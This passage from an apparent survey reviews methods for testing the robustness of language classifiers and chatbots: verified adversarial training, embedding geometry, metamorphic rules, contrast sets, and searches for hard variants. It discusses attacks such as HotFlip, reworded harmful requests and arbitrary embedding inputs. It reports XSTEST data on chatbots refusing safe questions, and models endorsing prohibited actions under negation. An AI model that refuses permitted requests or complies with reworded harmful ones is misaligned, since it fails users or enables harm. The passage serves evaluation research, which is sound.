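The vector the search ends on usually matches no text. Researchers hope that a network that is correct on the worst vectors in a region will also be correct on the real sentences there. This must hold if the network is correct everywhere in the region, but training only makes it correct on the vectors the search finds.

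Casadio and colleagues compared this with a simpler method, which adds changed sentences to the training data. The table shows the share of boxes that Marabou verified and the accuracy on ordinary test sentences. The boxes are the same as before, with word changes for the robot dataset and Polyjuice rewordings for the medical one.

| Training | Robot boxes verified | Robot accuracy | Medical boxes verified | Medical accuracy |
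|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.69% | 93.57% | 61.57% | 94.49% |
| Changed sentences added to the data | 11.30% | 94.59% | 38.22% | 93.19% |
| Adversarial, in cubes with ε = 0.05 | 41.93% | 92.24% | 66.22% | 95.04% |
| Adversarial, in the boxes | 45.12% | 92.37% | 82.24% | 93.49% |

Training on vectors clearly made the networks easier to verify, with little effect on accuracy. Training on extra sentences did not help, perhaps because they cover only a few points in each box. For the robot dataset, plain cubes worked almost as well as boxes, so most of the gain there did not depend on knowing how people might change a sentence.

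We can check whether the training carried over to real text by looking at how the networks classified changed test sentences. The recall and precision figures come from the later experiment with character changes, word changes and Vicuna's rewordings. Recall is the share of identity questions or medical queries that the network detected, and precision is the share of its detections that were correct.

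| Dataset and embedding model | Recall, ordinary | Recall, adversarial | Precision, ordinary | Precision, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, smallest model | 71.86% | 94.66% | 94.77% | 81.25% |
| Robot, largest model | 69.82% | 98.99% | 95.49% | 58.46% |
| Medical, smallest model | 89.64% | 95.17% | 95.20% | 92.38% |

Adversarial training helped the networks recognise changed sentences, but it also caused more false alarms. In the second row, an extreme case, the network had a recall of 99.80% and a precision of 60.18% on unchanged test sentences. If half of those sentences were identity questions, as in the full dataset, it also flagged about two-thirds of the others. Much of its apparent robustness therefore came from flagging most sentences. Some false alarms might be acceptable in a filter that sends doubtful questions to a safe scripted reply, but probably not that many.

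The same kinds of change produced both the altered test sentences and the training boxes, so these results do not show how the networks would handle an unfamiliar kind of rewording.

The same idea applies to language models, which turn each token into an embedding before processing it. Developers can perturb those embeddings during training and teach the model to keep giving an acceptable answer, such as refusing a harmful request. This is more appealing for a language model than for a small classifier, because searching through real prompts means running a much larger model many times. But the results above do not show that the method would work for language models. Casadio and colleagues trained only a small network on top of a fixed embedding model, with one vector per sentence, while a language model has a vector for every token and many layers that can change during training.

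Proving that a language model is robust is not yet practical. According to Casadio and colleagues, the best verifiers can handle networks with at most tens of millions of parameters, and even BERT has about 110 million. Developers therefore have to test the trained model by attacking it, and the attacks should use real text. A model that withstands perturbed embeddings may still fail on a complete rewording of a harmful request, because the rewording can be outside the region used in training. Developers also need to try harmless prompts, since a model that refuses everything would pass the attack test.

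Vectors that match no text matter more if an attacker can run the model on their own computer. The attacker can then skip the tokens and feed in any vector, so the threat model includes the whole ball. For a service that accepts only typed text, only the discrete ball matters.

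## Can a language model's own geometry or behaviour supply the distance?

Sentence embeddings often put a sentence close to its negation. A tester could measure distance with the model under test instead of a separate embedding model. Two inputs might count as close if their tokens have similar embeddings in the model's embedding table, or if the model outputs nearly the same probabilities for both.

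### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a space that looks flat close up and has the same number of dimensions everywhere. The Earth's surface is a two-dimensional example. According to the manifold hypothesis, real data lie near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the number of values used to represent each data point. The 2019 language model GPT-2 represents each token with 768 numbers, but its tokens might lie near a manifold with 10 or 20 dimensions.

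A small ball is a sensible neighbourhood on a gently bending sheet, because the straight-line distance between two nearby points is almost the same as the distance along the sheet. If the sheet is rolled up like a carpet, points on neighbouring layers are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet, so the ball's radius must be smaller than the gap between layers. If the sheet never bends too tightly, one radius works everywhere. Balls around different tokens would then be comparable, though nearby points could still have different meanings.

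A test can only reject manifolds that bend less than a chosen amount, because a vocabulary is finite and some smooth curve passes through any finite set of points.

### Counting a token's neighbours

*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests the hypothesis by counting how many tokens lie within a distance *r* of a given token. If tokens are spread evenly over a flat *d*-dimensional sheet, the count grows in proportion to *r*ᵈ, so doubling *r* multiplies the count by 4 in two dimensions and by 8 in three. A graph of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of *r* is then a straight line with slope *d*. If the slope changes by a statistically significant amount, the test rejects the manifold hypothesis at that token.

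They also tested a weaker hypothesis, that the tokens form a fibre bundle. This allows the slope to fall as the radius grows, but a rise still contradicts it. For example, the area of a small disc on a long strip of paper grows as *r*², but once the disc is wider than the strip, it gains area only along the strip's length.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Share of tokens | Fibre bundle rejected |
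|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 0.14% | 19 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0.10% | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 0.12% | 3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0.11% | 0 |

The rejections affect only about one token in a thousand, although the abstract describes them as frequent. At the rejection threshold of p = 0.001, 50,000 tests would produce about 50 rejections by chance, and 32,000 tests about 32. These figures are close to the numbers in the table, so the evidence depends heavily on the correction for multiple testing, which Robinson and his co-authors say their p-values include. The strongest cases do look real, because multiplying the smallest p-value in each model by the number of tokens, which is a strict correction, still gives about 0.01 or less.

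In GPT-2, about two-thirds of the rejected tokens can only start a word, such as "playground" and "laughable". Others are fragments such as "uddled". Robinson and colleagues suggest that multiple meanings may be one cause. "Affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb, and "aunder" is part of "launder", which applies to both clothes and money. They base this conjecture on examples picked out afterwards. Many ordinary words also have several meanings, and they do not compare the rejected tokens with the rest of the vocabulary.

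### A cluster of short embeddings

The same study found that the number of dimensions varied widely from token to token. At small radii, the middle half of GPT-2's tokens had between 20 and 531 dimensions. The estimates also depend heavily on the radius. For Llemma-7B, the median was 4,096 at small radii and 11 at larger ones. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024) had earlier estimated about 10 for tokens that contain no digits.

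Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, traces the highest dimension estimates to a cluster of embeddings very close to the origin. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two vectors of length 10 that point in unrelated directions are about 14 apart, but each is only about 10 from the cluster. Most tokens therefore have the same nearest neighbours, all at almost the same distance. The neighbour count jumps at that distance, which makes the slope very steep.

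Quemy removed the shortest 10% of GPT-2's embeddings and ran the 2025 test on 4,000 tokens. The median dimension fell from 507 to 41, and the share of tokens with a dimension above 300 fell from 82% to zero, so the large variation in dimension was mostly an artefact. The test still rejected the manifold hypothesis for two tokens, down from three, and Quemy does not explain why.

The cluster is also a problem for testers, because a ball around "good" may reach these short vectors before it reaches "fine". Scaling every embedding to length 1 usually fixes this, but it did not fully work for GLM-4.7, which has 485 near-zero embeddings that all point in the same direction and so end up at a single point.

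Theorists still disagree about how much smoothness to assume. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes a smooth manifold at every layer, including the token embeddings. Because of the rejections, *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes a smooth manifold only within small groups of related meanings.

### From tokens to prompts

Robinson and colleagues prove that the surrounding context in a prompt cannot permanently smooth out irregular tokens. If the space of single tokens is not a manifold but the space of n-token sequences is, then the space of (n + 1)-token sequences is not.

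They also give conditions under which the irregularities reach the output. Let *w* be the length of the context window in tokens, ℓ the length of each embedding, and *d* the dimension of a smooth space that contains all the tokens. Suppose someone collects *m* tokens of output, with

2*wd*/ℓ < *m* ≤ *w*.

For almost all possible transformers ("generic" ones), the output then preserves the shape of the input space, including its irregularities. Mistral-7B has *w* = ℓ = 4,096 and a *d* of 48 at small radii, so 97 tokens of output are enough. GPT-2 would need 1,038 tokens, more than its context window of 1,024, although it meets the condition with the lower dimension estimated at larger radii.

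The theorem is about shape, and a model's output can still change gradually where the shape is irregular. For example, a crossroads is not a manifold, because the roads near the crossing do not look like a single line, but the height of the ground still changes gradually as you drive through. A transformer is a continuous function of its input embeddings, so it can also respond gradually near an irregular token. Robinson and colleagues argued in 2024 that abrupt changes in dimension make a model unstable under small perturbations, but a change in dimension alone does not imply instability. The 2025 paper predicts that prompts containing rejected tokens will get less stable answers, and leaves the experiment to future work.

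A rejection therefore means that a ball around that token may not be comparable with balls of the same radius elsewhere. It does not show that prompts containing the token are fragile, and the absence of a rejection does not show that the space around a token is smooth.

### Between "apples" and "bananas"

The neighbour counts describe where tokens lie, but a ball also contains the vectors between them. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, studied how six open models respond to such vectors. They gave the models mixtures of the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas", moving gradually from one to the other. When they asked whether the mixture was red, Llama 3's answer moved smoothly between "yes" and "no". When they asked for its most common colour, Llama 3 and some of the other models answered "green" for some of the mixtures.

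They repeated this with 50 pairs of objects and four yes-or-no questions per pair. Both versions of a question had to have the same number of tokens, which left about 59% of the cases usable. In 21% of those, the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least five percentage points outside the range between its values for the two real words.

Marro and colleagues also changed how long a token lasts. A transformer gives each earlier token a weight when it processes the next one, and reducing that weight acts like shortening the token. As they shortened all four words in "apple apple apple apple", Llama 3's count fell from four to three, two and then one. Across a larger set of counting prompts, the models gave on average 2.9 times as many different answers as they would have if the count had stayed fixed.

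Because a transformer is continuous, the outputs had to change without jumps. More surprisingly, the models gave sensible answers to inputs that match no text. This supports searching for weaknesses in embedding space, but it does not establish what radius a tester should use. The output of a continuous function can still change steeply, and at its steepest, the change from one word to the other was on average about six times as fast as a steady change would be. A mixture can also produce "green" when neither word does, so a failure found between two words may never occur with real text.

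### Measuring distance at the output

A tester could also call two inputs close when the model gives nearly the same probabilities to its possible answers. For small changes, the Fisher metric does this. Suppose an embedding *x* changes by a small amount η. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is then approximately

KL(*p*(*y*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*y*|*x* + η)) ≈ ½ηᵀ*G*η, where *G* = Σ *p*(*y*|*x*) ∇log *p*(*y*|*x*) ∇log *p*(*y*|*x*)ᵀ.

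The sum runs over the possible answers *y*, and ∇ shows how fast each log-probability changes with each number in the embedding. The length of η is √(ηᵀ*G*η). Mathematicians say the metric is "pulled back" from the output to the input because it measures a change in the input by the resulting change in the output.

The tiny classifier with the score *s* = 2*a* − *b* gives "positive" the probability *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Because there are only two outcomes, the length of a small change is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) times the change in *s*.

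| Change | Change in *s* | Length at *p* = 0.5 | Length at *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* rises by 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.044 |
| *a* rises by 0.1 and *b* by 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first change is more than twice as long when the classifier is undecided as when it is confident. The second change has zero length, so different embeddings can be at distance zero.

When a model has few possible answers, most independent directions in its embedding space have zero length. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) shows that the number of independent directions with non-zero length can exceed neither the embedding's dimension nor the number of possible answers minus one. A classifier with two labels therefore has at most one such direction, even if its embeddings have 768 dimensions. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, so with 768-dimensional embeddings it could have up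 to 768.

The approximation is very good for small changes. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compared predicted and measured changes in output after small perturbations inside 11 models, and the median ratio was 1.000. Replacing a word is a much larger change, so for real texts, comparing the two texts' output probabilities directly is safer.

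### A test that every model passes

Measuring distance by the model's own output makes a robustness test circular. Suppose a classifier gives "The film was good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and the tester counts as neighbours all texts whose probability is within 0.1 of that. Every neighbour then has a probability of at least 0.85, so the classifier labels them all "positive" and passes the test. A classifier that ignores "not" also passes, because it gives "The film was not good" the same 0.95 probability, which puts the two texts at distance zero.

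The test can fail only when the original probability is within 0.1 of the 0.5 boundary, and the tester can check this without running the model on any neighbours. The Fisher metric has the same flaw because it shrinks the neighbourhood wherever the model is sensitive to changes in the input.

If a second model supplies the distance, the tested model can fail, but the test may miss errors that both models make. If both ignore "not", the second model treats "The film was not good" as a neighbour of "The film was good", the tested model labels both "positive", and the tester records a pass. In Morris's second-order examples, only the second model, used as a filter, was wrong. Someone may catch the resulting false failure by reading the text, but testers have little reason to read texts that passed.

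Models trained on similar text may well share mistakes. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* argues that models share much of their output geometry. Robinson and colleagues found different irregular tokens in Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B, even though the two have identical vocabularies, but models with different irregular tokens can still both misread "not". To find shared errors, a tester needs some contrast pairs that people have labelled.

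### Choosing what to test

The Fisher metric can still help a tester decide which inputs to examine first. The largest eigenvalue of *G*, written λmax, is the squared length of a unit step in the most sensitive direction. For the tiny classifier, λmax is 5*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1.25 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.24 at *p* = 0.95.

In *A Geometrical Approach to Finding Difficult Examples in Language*, Datta, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used λmax to score how fragile each text is. They took 1,000 Yelp reviews, repeatedly replaced 10–20% of the words with neighbours in embedding space, and recorded how often the label changed. The correlation between this frequency and λmax was 0.30 to 0.38 for three classifiers, and 0.21 to 0.31 on two news datasets.

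These correlations are weak, but the extremes differ a lot. About 85% of substitutions changed the label for the Yelp reviews with the highest scores, compared with about 10% for those with the lowest. The score may mostly reflect the classifier's confidence, since *p*(1 − *p*) is part of the formula. Datta and colleagues do not compare it with confidence alone, which is much easier to calculate.

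A low score does not mean that the classifier is right, because its prediction can also be stable when it misses changes that should matter. In a review that Datta and colleagues call robust, they changed "love" to "hate", the cast from "excellent" to "terrible" and the writing from "great" to "bad", and BERT still classified the review as positive. The edited review still opens by calling the show the best in years, but most readers would probably not call it positive.

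### Following a change through the layers

Comparing distances at two layers also avoids the circularity, because a model can turn a small distance at the first layer into a large one at the last. *SALMAN* (2025) combines the token vectors of each text into one vector and studies how the arrangement of texts changes between the two layers.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked six kinds of change through four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models, all small by current standards, using 300 passages from Wikipedia. The table gives results for the smallest GPT-2. Output change is the edit distance between the texts the model generated from the original and altered passages, divided by the length of the longer generated text. Prediction error measures how badly the model predicts each next token, and was 3.92 on unaltered text.

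| Change | Output change, 5% altered | Output change, 30% altered | Prediction error, 5% altered | Prediction error, 30% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 6.10 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 | 0.80 | 5.91 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 | 4.81 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 4.67 | 7.38 |
| WordNet synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 4.21 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 0.39 | 4.37 | 6.02 |

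The percentages are not comparable across rows. Altering 5% of characters changes about 23% of five-letter words, so its result is unsurprisingly close to that for replacing 30% of words. The order of the perturbations also depends on the measure. At 30%, random tokens and random words change the output about equally, but random tokens cause a much higher prediction error. Part of that error probably comes from the inserted tokens, which are hard to predict.

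Chan and colleagues compared the model's activations (the numbers each layer produces) for the original and altered passages. Similarity generally fell as they altered more of the text. It was lowest for random characters and typos, and stayed fairly high for shuffling. But a typo can split one token into several, which shifts every later token to a new position. The low similarity for typos is therefore partly due to comparing tokens that no longer line up.

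For random tokens and shuffling, which keep the number of tokens the same, they also copied activations from the original run into the altered run, one attention head at a time. An attention head is a component that passes information between tokens. Predictions tended to recover more when the restored head was one that tends to copy tokens into the output, with correlations of 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffling. The association remained after they controlled for each head's layer and size, but they do not claim that copying itself causes the recovery.

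They then compared random tokens with HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose replacements. Both methods changed the same positions, so the number of edits was identical. At 30%, HotFlip raised GPT-2's prediction error to 11.03, compared with 8.52 for random tokens, and it also did more damage to the other five models. Two texts at the same edit distance from the original can therefore have very different effects on a model.

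HotFlip uses the gradient to shortlist 50 tokens for each position, then tries each one. When Chan and colleagues cut the shortlist to a single token, the prediction error was 8.91, barely higher than with random tokens. This is partly because HotFlip keeps the original token if the candidate does not raise the error. Even so, the most sensitive direction at a point seems to be a poor guide to the effect of replacing a whole token. A tester can use gradients to list candidates, but still needs to run the model on the resulting texts.

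## Can rules for changing a text take the place of distance?

Testers can also check a system without measuring how close two texts are. They choose a way of changing a text, such as adding "not", and state in advance what should happen to the answer. Software engineers call this a metamorphic relation. They have used such relations since 1998 to test programs whose correct output is hard to work out. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, express a relation between two inputs as

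*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)).

If the inputs are related as *R*ᵢ describes, the answers should be related as *R*ₒ describes. Some rules require the answer to stay the same, while others require it to change in a known way:

| Rule | "The film was good." becomes | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a noun with a synonym | The movie was good. | same |
| Reword the sentence | An enjoyable thriller. | same |
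| Add "not" | The film was not good. | negative |
| Replace the full stop with an exclamation mark | The film was good! | at least as positive |

Local robustness is a special case, in which *R*ᵢ is "within distance ε" and *R*ₒ is "equal". Every text within a radius has the same expected result, whereas each rule can have its own. Any radius in word edits that includes "An enjoyable thriller" also includes "The film was not good", but two rules can cover both.

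A rule compares the system's answers to the original and changed texts, so the tester does not need the correct answer for either. But a system can be wrong about both texts and still pass. A classifier that labels every review "positive" passes every rule that requires the same answer. It fails a rule that requires the label to change when "not" is added, but a classifier that always swaps "positive" and "negative" passes that rule too. The tester needs at least one correct label to catch the second classifier.

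### Half a million rule tests

Cho and his co-authors collected 191 rules from 44 papers. The most common kind of rule requires the answer to stay the same, and the next most common requires it to differ. They ran 36 of the rules on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, models from 2023 and 2024, in about 560,000 tests. On average, the models' answers broke the rule in 18% of the tests. GPT-4 did best, at 14%.

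| Rule | Expected answer | Tests that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add keyboard typos | same | 21% |
| Replace words with antonyms | different | 27% |
| Add a negation | different | 27% |
| Swap two names in a symmetrical relation | same | 6% |
| Swap two names in an asymmetrical relation | opposite relation | 80% |

The last two rows show the same edit with different correct answers. Swapping Anna and Ben should leave "married to" unchanged but turn "parent of" into "child of". The models handled the swap when the correct answer stayed the same but mostly failed when it changed.

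A broken rule does not always indicate a fault in the model. When Cho and colleagues checked 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were genuine. Some false alarms may have come from the more complicated changes, such as paraphrasing, which Hermes 2 carried out and nobody formally validated. Others may have arisen because two free-text answers can mean the same thing in different words. The researchers compared such answers by embedding similarity, with thresholds of 0.8 for "same" and 0.4 for "different". The rules therefore remove the need to measure distance between inputs, but comparing open-ended answers still involves a distance measure.

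### CheckList

CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced, helps testers think of rules. It is a grid with a row for each ability, such as handling negation or names, and three columns:

- a minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers;
- an invariance test makes a change that should leave the answer the same;
- a directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer a certain way.

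Testers can write many examples at once with a template such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." With three negations, four verbs and five things, this template gives 60 sentences.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services in late 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows failure rates for some of the tests.

| Test | Expected answer | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
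|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a location | same | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Change a person's name | same | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Add a phrase like "You are lame." | not more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | positive or neutral | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

BERT and RoBERTa were about two percentage points apart on ordinary test sentences (92.7% and 94.8% accuracy), but their failure rates in the last row differ by 78 points. Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of how a model handles a construction that is rare in the test set. But sentences from one template are very similar, so a failure rate of 100% may reflect a single fault counted hundreds of times.

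### Semantic robustness

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska turned rules of this sort into a formal alternative to local robustness. Their definition starts from an oracle, an ideal judge that gives the correct answer to every text that fits the task and rejects the rest. For film reviews, the oracle would label "the movie was not good" as negative and reject a recipe for risotto. A linguistic rule *R* turns a text *s* into a set of new texts *S*′, none of which the oracle rejects. A model is τ-semantically robust to *R* at *s* if

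E[*p*′] ≥ *p* − τ,

where *p* is the model's performance on the task and E[*p*′] is its average performance on the new texts. Both run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. If two labels are equally common, an accuracy of 90% is a *p* of 0.8. With τ = 0.1, the model then needs at least 0.7 on the new texts, which is 85% accuracy.

This definition compares the model's answers with the correct ones instead of with its original answer, so it covers changes that reverse the label. It also allows some failures, because it only restricts the average. That suits a tester who wants to know whether a model understands negation, but not one worried about an attacker, because an attacker needs only one failure.

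No real oracle exists, so La Malfa and Kwiatkowska wrote templates with the label fixed in advance. Their templates covered three phenomena:

- shallow negation, meaning negation without double negatives, as in "It is false that this comedy movie is very good";
- mixed sentiment, such as a bad plot in a good film;
- sarcasm, such as asking someone to throw the film into the ocean.

They trained 20 small networks of each of four designs, with about 40,000 parameters per network, on sentences from film reviews. All four designs averaged about 90% accuracy on ordinary test sentences. On the templates, average accuracy was 40–48% for negation, 47–55% for mixed sentiment and 47–56% for sarcasm, roughly what guessing would give.

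La Malfa and Kwiatkowska then trained two of the designs to give the same answer throughout a ball around each text's embedding. The table compares these models with ordinarily trained ones and with BERT.

| Model and training | Negation | Mixed sentiment | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ordinary | 40.3% | 47.1% | 51.4% |
| Fully connected, ball with ε = 0.001 | 38.5% | 29.2% | 43.3% |
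| Fully connected, ball with ε = 0.01 | 42.5% | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Convolutional, ordinary | 37.5% | 47.6% | 48.0% |
| Convolutional, ball with ε = 0.001 | 49.5% | 54.0% | 63.5% |
| Convolutional, ball with ε = 0.01 | 47.2% | 44.9% | 16.5% |
| BERT, ordinary | 79.3% | 69.7% | 84.5% |

Training on balls mostly didn't help. The convolutional networks improved on negation by a statistically significant amount, but only to about the level of guessing. Their sarcasm scores are close to meaningless, because at ε = 0.001 the standard deviation between networks was about 40 percentage points. Both sarcasm templates printed in the paper are negative reviews, so a network that tends to predict "negative" could score well without recognising any sarcasm.

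The balls were also tiny. The embeddings were about 3.17 across, and moving all 50 numbers in a word's embedding by 0.01 shifts it by 0.07, so many balls may have contained no other word. Larger balls might not have done better, because this training teaches a network to keep its answer, while negation requires the answer to change.

BERT was 90% accurate on ordinary sentences, no better than the small networks, but it did far better than they did on all three phenomena. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that its earlier training on a huge amount of text explains the difference. Adding examples of a phenomenon to the training data also helped some small networks, raising one design's accuracy on negation from 47.7% to 63.9%.

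Some of the labels are debatable. One template produces sentences like "This horror movie is not very bad" and labels them positive, whereas CheckList accepts either "positive" or "neutral" for a negated criticism.

### Negation in newer models

Negation still causes errors in models newer than the small networks and BERT. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tested six base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Their predictions responded to the negation more than 95% of the time, but were often wrong. Accuracy was much lower on negated prompts than on positive ones, where every model scored at least 88.7%.

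The form of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation appeared as a prefix (as in "unhappy") or as the word "not". It also cites an audit of ethical decisions in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation. Chatbots may do better than base models. In earlier work summarised by the paper, larger models were no better at noticing negation, or were even worse, unless they had been trained to follow instructions.

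### Contrast sets

A rule that reliably reverses the correct answer is hard to write. Adding "not" works for "The film was good", but a long review may praise the acting, criticise the plot and never state a verdict. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, point out that a program could usually make such changes only if it could already do the task. They had experts edit the texts by hand.

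A contrast set extends the idea of a contrast pair. It contains texts close to an original, usually with a different correct answer. Formally, it is a sample from

{(*x*′, *y*′) : *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε},

where *y*′ is the correct answer to *x*′. Gardner and colleagues never specify *d*, and rely on experts to judge what counts as a small change. A model is consistent on a set if it gets every text right, including the original.

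They built sets for ten datasets, and most edits took one to three minutes. The table shows three of the datasets. The parsing task is to decide which word a phrase like "with forks" belongs to.

| Dataset and task | Original texts | Edited texts | Consistent sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, film review sentiment | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| UD English, parsing | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

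Researchers who had not written the edits scored almost as well on edited film reviews (93.9%) as on the originals (94.3%), so the edited texts were not simply harder to read.

In the IMDB sentiment data, each set has one original review and one edited review. BERT was wrong on 6.2% of originals and 15.8% of edited reviews, which add up to 22.0%. It got at least one of the two wrong in 22.2% of sets. If the 6.2% figure holds for the originals in these sets, BERT almost never got both versions wrong. We would expect this if it usually failed by giving the same answer to both.

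### Two opposite faults

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes sensitivity adversarial examples from invariance adversarial examples. In a sensitivity example, a change to the input changes the system's answer although the correct answer stays the same. In an invariance example, the correct answer changes but the system's answer does not.

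Tests based on a radius detect only excessive sensitivity, so a system can pass them and still be excessively invariant. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier of handwritten digits certified at a radius of 0.4 per pixel. For 87% of test images, a proof guaranteed that the classifier would keep the original label everywhere within that radius. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand, staying within the radius, to make them look like different digits. For 88% of these, at least 70% of the people who judged them agreed on a new label. The proof was valid, but the radius was too large for the task, and the classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the 50 images.

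Other defences had the same problem. An undefended network matched the human label on 51% of the automatically altered digits that people agreed had changed, while five defended networks matched it on only 8% to 27%.

The trade-off arises whenever the distance does not match the task. Let ε\* be the size of the smallest change that alters the correct answer, which is one word edit for "The film was good". If some inputs further away than ε\* still have the original answer, a radius below ε\* does not cover them. A radius of ε\* or more requires the same answer for at least one input that needs a different one.

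Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that would solve this is as hard as the original problem. Suppose a distance always puts inputs with the same correct answer closer together than inputs with different answers. Given one labelled example of each class, a program could then label any new input correctly by finding the nearest example, without needing the classifier.

Rules avoid this trade-off because they do not set the same expectation for every text within a radius, so a system can pass both a synonym test and a negation test. Testers have to measure both faults to find out whether real systems do.

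### Safe questions that look unsafe

In *XSTEST*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured both faults in chatbots. They wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process, and made small edits to create 200 unsafe questions, such as how to kill a person. A good chatbot should answer the safe questions and refuse the unsafe ones.

The table shows the share of questions each model fully refused, with partial refusals in brackets. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's question.

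| Model | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38.0% (21.6%) | 99.5% (0.5%) |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0% (15.6%) | 97.5% (2.5%) |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% (0.8%) | 23.5% (12.5%) |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% (9.2%) | 87.5% (9.0%) |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% (2.0%) | 97.5% (2.0%) |

Looking at only one column would be misleading, because Llama 2 with its original prompt would seem the safest model, or Mistral without a prompt the most helpful. Adding a safety prompt to either model made it refuse more unsafe questions but also more safe ones. GPT-4 did well on both, which suggests that this trade-off was avoidable. These are 2023 models, so the scores are useful mainly as an illustration.

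Röttger and colleagues think the models relied too heavily on words like "kill". With its original prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of 25 questions about safe settings such as video games, often after acknowledging that the setting was a game.

Röttger and colleagues read the responses themselves to identify refusals, since refusals take many forms. They also tried a program that looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry". It wrongly recorded a refusal when GPT-4 began its answer to a question about disposing of a dead hamster by saying it was sorry to hear about the hamster.

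### Templates that calculate the answer

For some tasks, a formula can supply the correct answer after every change. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, used templates for problems in arithmetic, finance and engineering. In one, a person peels *a* shrimps a minute and cooks them in batches of *b*, with each batch taking *t* minutes. Preparing *m* shrimps takes

*m*/*a* + (*m*/*b*) × *t* minutes.

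With *a* = 6, *b* = 30, *t* = 10 and *m* = 90, the answer is 15 + 30 = 45. Replacing shrimps with onions leaves the answer at 45, while raising *m* to 120 changes it to 60. The same template therefore tests both kinds of change without anyone having to label the results.

A template can have far too many variants to test them all. Testers usually pick some at random, but Mondorf and colleagues search for difficult ones, a method they call logic-preserving difficulty scaling. They record the model's average activations, *H*, while it writes a response. They then compare *H* with the activations for 200 responses to other variants that the model answered correctly:

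(*H* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*H* − μ).

Here μ is the average of the 200 and Σ describes their spread, so a deviation counts for more in directions where correct responses vary little. For Llama 3.1 8B on the arithmetic problems, a wrongly answered variant had a higher score than a correctly answered one about 80% of the time. This score is also a distance, but it only helps choose which variants to test from those the template allows.

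The search changes one detail at a time, keeps the 16 variants with the highest scores, and repeats this for 15 rounds. The table shows how far accuracy fell from the original arithmetic problems to the variants the search tried.

| Model | Drop on random variants | Drop on searched variants |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7% | 17.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 9.0% |

Llama 3.1 70B was the most robust of the models tested, with a drop of 2.3% under the search. But even its accuracy was only 42% on the hardest 5% of the variants found. Training on hard variants raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on templates left out of the training from 69.3% to 83.0%, while training on easier ones raised it to 72.9%.

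A random sample still gives a better estimate of how often a typical variant fails, because the search is designed to find failures. Two problems with the same logic can also differ in difficulty. Mondorf and colleagues note that moderately difficult variants often led to small arithmetic errors, so some of the drop may come from harder sums rather than a failure to recognise the same problem. All the models were open, with at most 72 billion parameters, so the results do not show how the strongest current systems would perform.

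### What rules leave out

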